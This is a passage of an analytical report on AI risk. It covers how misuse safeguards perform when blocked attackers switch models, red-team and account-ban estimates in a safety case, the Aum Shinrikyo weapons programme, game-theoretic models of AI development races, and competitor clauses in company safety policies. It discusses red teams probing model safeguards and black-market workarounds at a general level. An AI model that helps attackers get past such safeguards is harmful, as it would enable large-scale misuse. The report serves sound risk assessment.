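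Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with one company's model and 10 per cent succeed, giving 10 successes. The company adds a safeguard that stops 90 of the attempts, and the other 10 produce 1 success. But 54 of the 90 blocked attempts move to another company's less useful model, where 7 per cent succeed. This adds 3.8 successes, for a total of 4.8. The safeguard has cut successful attacks by 52 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent it would have if no attempts had moved.

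In general, if b is the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks, m the share of blocked attempts that move to another model, and r that model's success rate relative to the first, the cut is b(1 − mr). In this example it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 52 per cent. If every blocked attacker moved, the cut would be 27 per cent, and if the other model were also just as good, it would be zero. The company can measure b on its own servers, but m depends on how determined the attackers are, and r changes whenever a competitor releases something better. Zhipu still got much of what it wanted after switching away from Claude Fable, which suggests that neither m nor r is always small.

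The company's 90 per cent is still correct as a measure of how much the safeguard reduces the danger added by its own release. If it had never released its model, and the same 60 per cent of attackers had used the other one, they would have had 4.2 successes. Releasing the model without a safeguard raises the total to 10, an increase of 5.8. Releasing it with the safeguard raises the total to 4.8, an increase of about 0.6, which is 90 per cent smaller. A government that wants fewer attacks should use the smaller figure, which measures the fall in total successes from 10 to 4.8, and would gain more by persuading the second company to add a safeguard too.

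### Persistence and bans in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm. Some of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike the ransomware estimate, theirs includes a variable for attackers' persistence, which they call willingness to pay and measure in time.

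The developer hires a red team, people who try to get harmful answers out of the model, and records how long each of them takes. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total, but leaves their accounts open so they have more time to look for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a replacement takes two days and a red-teamer would have lost 15 accounts, the bans add 30 days.

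The developer then combines these delays with estimates of how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work and how much work attackers are willing to do. The table shows an invented case with 100 attackers, where getting around the safeguards and bans takes three months.

| Attackers | Time they will spend | Chance of success without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
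| 60 | 1 month | 1% | 0 |
| 30 | 4 months | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 12 months | 20% | 15% |
| **Expected successes** | | **4.1** | **1.8** |

The safeguards remove 56 per cent of the expected successes, and the ten most persistent attackers account for most of the rest. If 20 attackers were willing to spend a year and only 50 would stop after a month, the remaining expected successes would rise from 1.8 to 3.3. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of very persistent attackers, which the developer has to estimate largely from expert opinion. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened even if it had never released the model.

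When Anthropic banned the operator of a platform for life scientists, the operator was back within days, which fits counting a ban as a delay. But that operator was buying access for dozens of people, so each lost much less time than a lone attacker would. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for such sharing. Their red team also searches black markets for ways around the safeguards, and the developer buys up any that a novice could afford.

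Time does not measure everything that deters attackers. The hypothetical developer reports its worst users to the police, and a serious risk of arrest may deter even someone prepared to spend a year on a plot. Leaving this out makes the estimate more cautious, which suits a safety case. But it also gives the developer no credit for reporting users, even if attackers fear that more than any other safeguard.

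The argument also applies only to novices with less than $30,000, and the developer must show separately that the model gives no dangerous help to anyone else. The red team must be more skilled than the average novice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for giving Google DeepMind's testers an advantage. Because a real attacker may try much harder than an employee, it suggests telling the red team how the safeguards work or loosening the safeguards during the test. Such tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the paper says that connecting this to overall risk needs more research.

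### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is an example of an attacker at the persistent end of the scale. In 1990, after its candidates had failed badly in a parliamentary election, members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. They tried again in 1993, and that summer released anthrax from the roof of a building in the city. These attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Scientists later found that the anthrax closely matched a harmless strain used in an animal vaccine.

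Aum's failure with biological weapons led it to switch to the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Unlike the blocked attackers in the displacement example, who moved to something less useful, Aum moved to a weapon that worked better, so its early failures were a poor guide to its later danger. Zhang estimates that the sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 prices and places it in the highest tier for money. Aum's money had not produced a working biological weapon.

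Police attention had mixed effects. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near an Aum compound, and the sect destroyed most of its stock and disguised its factory. In March its leaders learned that a large police raid was coming. They had a new batch made hurriedly and released on the subway two days before the raid, apparently to disrupt the investigation. The batch was impure, which probably saved many lives.

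Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They concluded that repeated accidents had not deterred the sect, but that police pressure had severely disrupted its work. The decision rule suggests why Aum paused after the January report but attacked when threatened with a raid. In January it could still hope to avoid the loss by hiding the evidence. By March its leaders expected to be arrested whether they attacked or not, so the threat no longer gave them a reason to hold back.

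The Aum case can't show how the group would have responded to earlier pressure, because for years the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation. It is also an extreme case, famous because the group eventually succeeded, and sects that failed once and gave up have left few records. But an estimate has to allow for a few groups like Aum. A group with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, even if it learns nothing from its failures.

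## How models of an AI race represent a rival developer

Theorists who study races between AI developers work out a rival's choices from its incentives, whereas misuse estimates usually take the attacker's choices from expert opinion. The theorists write down what each developer gains by winning, what it loses in a disaster and what it knows about the others. Then they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would want to change its own choice alone. An assessor can use such a model to forecast how many precautions a rival will drop, but the forecast depends on the incentives the theorist assumed.

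### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

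A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

Suppose two teams, A and B, have an enmity of 1, and μ is 2. A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 0.9. The danger depends on what they know:

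- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also endanger the victories the team would have had anyway, and with these numbers the gain never exceeds the loss.
- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half its capability. A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.45, so A wins with a score of 0.6 against 0.45. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent.
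- If both teams know both capabilities, A can't stay at 0.6. B could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and B prefers a 30 per cent chance of success to A's victory, which is worth nothing to it. A has to keep cutting until B has no safety left to give up. That happens when A's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

The danger comes from the leader, which knows that a close rival would give up every precaution to win. If the gap had been more than 1, A could have chosen complete safety and still won. Knowing a rival's position therefore helps when the gap is wide and does harm when it is narrow. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

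| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and adding three teams makes it much more dangerous. In the third row, with moderate enmity and little difference in capability, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so even in this model more information does not always increase the danger. Ignorance is always safest, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers today can at least compare their rivals' released models with their own.

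The model contains no term for risk tolerance. Team A accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster because its rival is close and it loses everything by coming second, so it resembles the cornered actor more than the bold one. Every team has the same values, which builds mirror-imaging into the model. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams, but an assessor who suspects a particular rival is unusually reckless would have to add that to the model.

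### How decisive the race is

In that race the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, limit it to two states and let the weaker performer sometimes win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

Pr(i wins) = exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

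The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a lead in performance results in victory. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1, 86 per cent when m is 6, and almost always when m is 20. The earlier model is the case in which m is infinite.

A developer gains more from cutting safety when the race is more decisive. Suppose two equally capable rivals with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each wins half the time and so has a 40 per cent chance of building a successful AI. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 52 per cent when decisiveness (m) is 1 and to 65 per cent when m is 6. Its chance of building a successful AI becomes 37 per cent or 45 per cent respectively, so the cut helps only in the more decisive race. Rivals who know that they are equally capable end up at a safety level of 2/(me), where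 e is enmity, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With an enmity of 1, they take no risk when m is 2 or less, but the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when m is 6.

Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. As decisiveness (m) falls, close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer secures victory. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states that know they are weak, and they change their behaviour more slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition above a decisiveness of about 6. The difference can be slight even when the higher score always wins. In that case, the older formulas put the chance of disaster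 for the same values at 49 per cent under both conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works and high when they are improving an existing technology. Training a larger version of a current AI model looks like improving an existing technology, but a change of method could quickly leave developers searching for an idea that works.

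They support the theory with historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The Americans, believing they were far behind, rushed to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. Accurate public information would probably have calmed that race. Their example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40 estimates of the uranium it needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published freely. As the estimates converged, American scientists became secretive and pressed ahead, although Edward Teller had feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in those years, which would explain the secrecy and haste without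 any change in decisiveness.

### Shared danger and unequal positions

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a developer that finishes second may also have run dangerous tests along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both states become less careful, because a state's caution slows it down just as much but removes only part of the danger. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows either one's capability, each chooses half the safety it otherwise would (unless it was already at the maximum).

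Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an illustrative estimate of this effect. In his calibrated model, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule limiting their research. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less. He also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This differs from the model in which public information does harm, where teams know each other's positions but can still pull ahead by dropping precautions. Illicit distillation is a partial, involuntary form of sharing gains, since it shortens the time for which a leader can profit from being first.

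A common pace also requires each developer to notice when another breaks it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that have agreed to go slowly. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and cheating goes unnoticed for six months, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. An agreement fails with any delay in detection if the danger is small enough, but can hold however long detection takes if the danger is so large that neither firm wants to go faster. Between these extremes, detection time affects whether an agreement can hold, and an outside evaluator working inside each firm, such as the American testing organisation METR, could shorten it. A race remains possible at any level of danger, however, because a firm that expects its rival to race will want to race too.

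*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. It sets the chance that racing leads to catastrophe at 15 per cent and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Depending on the size of that harm and the gap between the states, both may pause, both may race, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

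As an invented example of how this last case arises, suppose the leader wins 90 per cent of the time if the two states make the same choice, but only 60 per cent if it pauses while the laggard races. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −3.

| State and situation | Value of pausing | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard races | 0.42 | 0.32 | Pauses |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 0.10 | 0.16 | Races |

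Both states dislike catastrophe equally and differ only in their position in the race. An assessor who saw the leader pause and the laggard carry on might therefore mistake the effect of the laggard's position for recklessness. This is the practical reason for O'Neill's condition that risk tolerance be compared only between actors in matching situations.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Their evidence includes expert statements and American opinion polls, one of which found that 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on the beliefs of the people who would decide in Washington and Beijing, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what those people believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,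 which campaigns for such a prohibition and conducted some of the polling.

### Why a rival may not believe a warning

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that strong evidence of danger would slow all developers. If the danger is the same whoever wins, a developer faces it whether it stops or not, so a higher estimate of the damage does not affect its decision. A warning can even speed up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a company thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. Winning then cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, and that cut is worth twice as much if a disaster would do twice as much damage. On this view, a small disaster would slow developers only if it led governments to change their incentives, for example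 by making companies liable for the harm.

The argument so far assumes that rivals believe the warning. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers the case where they don't. Two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each laboratory gains when the other slows down, so each has reason to suspect that the other's evidence exaggerates the danger, even when it is accurate.

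Suspecting a competitor of selective reporting can greatly reduce how much a company should believe its warning. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a type of AI system is dangerous. Its competitor reports an alarm from a test that always detects real danger but also gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the system is safe. If the competitor had announced this single test in advance, the company should use Bayes' theorem to raise its estimate to 53 per cent. If the competitor instead ran ten such tests and reported only the alarm, it would have had an alarm to report 65 per cent of the time even if the system was safe, so the company should raise its estimate only to about 15 per cent. The model similarly shows that a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares.

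A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, presumably because an exaggeration would soon be exposed. This is a problem for the most advanced laboratory, which is likely to meet a new danger first, when its competitors are least able to check its claim. Iraq had a comparable problem in 1995, when it made more truthful declarations and inspectors became more suspicious.

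The model's other result is a trap in which laboratories set their risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which they would act) too high because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose each laboratory loses 5 if both undertake the safety project, and a laboratory that acts alone loses a further 20 in market position. The project prevents a disaster in which each would lose 100. Together they should act when the chance of disaster exceeds 5 per cent, but neither will act alone below 25 per cent, so a convincing warning of a 15 per cent chance leaves both inactive. In the model, this is called a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some systems to stay in a state they reached earlier. A rival's inaction after a warning is therefore poor evidence of whether it believed the warning.

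### Promising not to exploit a lead

A developer could also try to calm its rivals by promising not to use a victory against them, which amounts to lowering e. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might do this. They worry that another government may attack preemptively if it expects AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against any opponent.

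The size of the problem depends on how much the other government is sure of. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the other country's independence. Together these give a 6 per cent chance of conquest. If the government counts preventive war as a loss of 20 and conquest as a loss of 100, and war would certainly prevent conquest, then war is worthwhile only when the chance of conquest is above 20 per cent, so the government waits. A government that is certain of the first two points sees a 40 per cent chance of conquest and attacks. To stop it, American promises would have to convince it that the chance of Washington using the advantage this way is below 20 per cent.

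Patell and Guest draw on research into costly signals, which are credible because sending them would hurt a state that didn't mean them. One kind is "tying hands", which means making it more damaging to break a promise later, as when a president makes a commitment in public. They give two reasons why such signals may fail here. The first is the power shift problem, in which the gains from exploiting the advantage could be so large that an aggressive government would promise restraint now and accept the penalty afterwards. The second is the type shift problem, in which a sincere government may be replaced or may change its mind once it has the power. Libya went through something like this, since the American president who helped to overthrow Gaddafi in 2011 was not the one who had reassured him in 2003.

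The alternative is to make exploitation difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their most effective options, such as systems that degrade automatically, depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. More immediate measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. They think it is hard to make restraint credible to a rival that is certain of American dominance, and easier if the rival has realistic doubts. Restraint may need to be convincing only until the rival expects to catch up.

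Private companies are building the most powerful American systems, but foreign officials may not separate them from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American power. Foreign officials could doubt a company's promise of restraint because they attribute its plans to Washington, and doubt a government's promise because it doesn't bind the company.

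### Falling behind in an experiment

All these models derive behaviour from assumed incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behaved in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

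Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were level. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

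Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe as often as those in the 60 per cent group. Participants' choice among six gambles before the race, a standard measure of willingness to take risks, did not predict how they played. The 10 per cent group did seem to choose Unsafe somewhat more often, based on the regressions and effect sizes, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

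The payoffs help explain why raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win. It adds a setback risk of about 7 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 10 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move raises the average payoff from 59 to about 99, so a player could sensibly ignore the difference between the groups.

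After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people copied their rivals. If a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Part of this may come from careless people happening to be paired together. The form of analysis the researchers had registered in advance allows for differences between pairs. It gives a multiplier of about 1.3, which is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

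The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe. The data give only modest support to prospect theory, which would predict more risk-taking from people who are behind.

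Race position was still a better predictor than the gamble. A real developer's risk tolerance may still matter, because one choice among small gambles is a noisy measure of how much risk a person would take with a company or a country. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the game, so the associations do not establish causes. More than half the participants came from South Africa or Poland, the race lasted minutes, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. If setbacks had also hurt the rival, people might have been more careful, or less careful by the logic of shared hazard.

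### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage, rather than trust, to restrain rivals. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees another approaching dominance through AI could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. If every state knows this, each has reason not to start such a project.

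In the decision rule, sabotage replaces exposure. The chance q that a developer loses its project is the chance that a rival detects the project, multiplied by the chance that the rival then decides to attack and the chance that the attack works. If these are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, q is about 50 per cent, and a developer that tolerates a 40 per cent chance of loss will hold back. If the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent, q drops to 28 per cent and the same developer goes ahead.

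A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites, but an outside observer can't see whether its computers are training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. A rival might therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

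The theory also requires an unusual combination of attitudes to risk. Because the threat is mutual, each state must be bold enough to attack a nuclear-armed rival's project and cautious enough to give up its own for fear of such an attack. These attitudes are compatible if states will risk more to avoid being dominated than to dominate others. But a state willing to risk war to stop a rival may also be willing to retaliate after an attack on its own laboratories, which would make sabotage more dangerous for both.

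Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a further objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If developers secure their projects well enough against cyberattack, only the threat of a missile strike remains, which is less credible and far more dangerous to carry out. They also doubt that a leader could keep its advantage, since a rival might steal its model's weights. These two points are in tension, because better security would weaken the threat of sabotage but also make theft of the weights less likely and the race more worth winning.

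Critics also question whether AI could bring the dominance that is supposed to provoke sabotage. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligent AI, but they add that even unjustified fear may be enough to make states attack. This helps the defenders of MAIM, who need rivals to believe in the danger, but it also makes the arrangement less reassuring, since a mistaken belief would trigger sabotage as readily as a correct one. Scholars differ widely on how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

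Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have been accused of encouraging attacks. They reply that they are analysing incentives states already have, as Cold War strategists did, and that a carefully maintained balance could prevent escalation. Hendrycks and a co-author have also argued that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest answer that Hendrycks overlooks the possibility of building such trust deliberately.

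The nearest real case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. The sabotage held the programme back for a time but did not deter Iran, perhaps because the country had already accepted large penalties to pursue it.

### Which assumptions have been measured

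Some of the assumptions change the size of a result, and others reverse it.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to lose (e) | Whether rivals race at all | Argument only, and experts disagree |
| Decisiveness (m) | Whether knowing a rival's position is harmful | Readings of a few historical races |
| Danger from racing | How costly a catastrophe must be before states pause | Surveys of AI researchers |
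| Time to detect a rival's speed-up | Whether a common pace or a threat of sabotage holds | No direct measurement |
| Response to a rival's last move | Whether carelessness spreads | One online experiment |
| Rivals share the same values | Whether the forecast fits a particular rival | Usually assumed, not tested |

Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 per cent danger as a reasonable figure between several survey results that measure different things, so it is less solid than the word "surveys" suggests. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while other surveys covered bad outcomes in general. None measured how much danger a state would add by racing instead of pausing.

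Two of the unmeasured quantities could be measured. Researchers could estimate decisiveness from past model releases by checking how often the developer with more computing power and staff produced the stronger model and how long its lead lasted. An inspector working inside a company could test detection time by trying to spot a speed-up that the company had secretly arranged as an exercise.

Enmity is harder to measure, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. For evenly matched rivals, the safety level is 2/(me), which depends only on the product of decisiveness (m) and enmity (e). A developer with m = 8 and e = 0.5 and one with m = 4 and e = 1 would both choose a safety level of 0.5. Better evidence about the technology might change the first developer's mind, since it mainly believes that small leads decide the race. The second is more concerned about losing and would need a credible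 promise to change course.

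## What company policies and government strategies assume about rivals

Developers have put some of their assumptions about rivals in writing. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have published safety policies that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several of these policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. To apply the clause, the company has to judge how far along and how cautious its rivals are, and the clause's wording determines what happens when the company can't tell.

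### The competitor clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that covers its most dangerous models, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

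The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has three clauses for different situations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, and DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month treats a model as a critical risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally capable model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

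| Clause | Situation | What the company must know about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | That the release has really changed the risks | It may loosen its requirements, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, when ahead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | Clear evidence about every competitor's progress | It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
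| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make strong safety arguments | Strong evidence about all of them | It must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Anthropic could copy the safeguard at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that the safeguard is in use | It must make a significant effort to match the result, but need not delay |
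| Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar protections | Not specified | It may not adopt some protections itself |
| Meta | Other tools already make the same harm possible | What those tools can do | Its model may count as less dangerous |

The first two Anthropic clauses apply only to models that can automate AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined these as models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic added that it would not consider this threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

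OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have opposite defaults when the company knows nothing about its rivals. OpenAI's requirements stay as they are, because it has to confirm a change before it can loosen them. Anthropic's first two clauses don't apply, so they don't oblige it to delay. The second is especially hard to trigger because it needs strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive laboratory is enough to release Anthropic from that obligation. If there are five relevant competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of supplying such evidence, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent.

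Anthropic's first clause also requires the company to forecast what competitors will "soon" develop, whereas OpenAI's clause applies after a release that anyone can see. Anthropic's obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival that catches up, by research or illicit distillation, also removes a reason for Anthropic to wait. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause for other reasons, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April after readers found the wording unclear.

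### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a stricter default. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. An earlier version, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

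Anthropic explained giving up its pledge as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it based the decision on a forecast about its rivals.

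Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the new policy. Tests of dangerous abilities had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the American government had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

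The announcement contains little evidence that particular rivals would carry on regardless, and some evidence against this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. However, those steps were affordable, and Anthropic expects the next ones to be far more expensive. The companies may also have acted for other reasons, since the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November.

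Defenders of the change can point out that the old pledge was never wholly unconditional, since earlier versions warned that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Critics reply that if Anthropic meant to pause only if others did, it could have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because people had judged Anthropic by the commitments it abandoned. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and considers the specific commitments a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them.

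The earlier policy included the reservation, but as an exception to a rule that Anthropic must stop. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only in the situations it lists. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update so far. Other companies could now cite Anthropic's reasoning to weaken their own policies, which would give Anthropic more grounds for its forecast.

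The new policy limits Anthropic's use of what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that it can proceed because its systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision when the risk across the industry is high, the company must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, must both approve.

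Even an honest marginal analysis can mislead if every developer uses one. Suppose five developers each add an independent 4 per cent chance of disaster. The combined chance is about 18 per cent. If one developer stopped, it would fall only to about 15 per cent, so each can truthfully claim that stopping would change little.

### They will proceed, so we must

Anthropic's reasoning is one form of an argument that companies and governments both use. It has five premises:

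1. If we stop, at least one rival will carry on.
2. Our stopping would not slow that rival much.
3. The rival would be less careful than we are, or would use its success in worse ways.
4. By carrying on, we make a good outcome more likely.
5. No other available measure, such as a joint pause, would work better.

The American government relies most on the third premise. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times two months earlier that he worried that if the United States paused, China would not, and Americans would be subject to Chinese AI.

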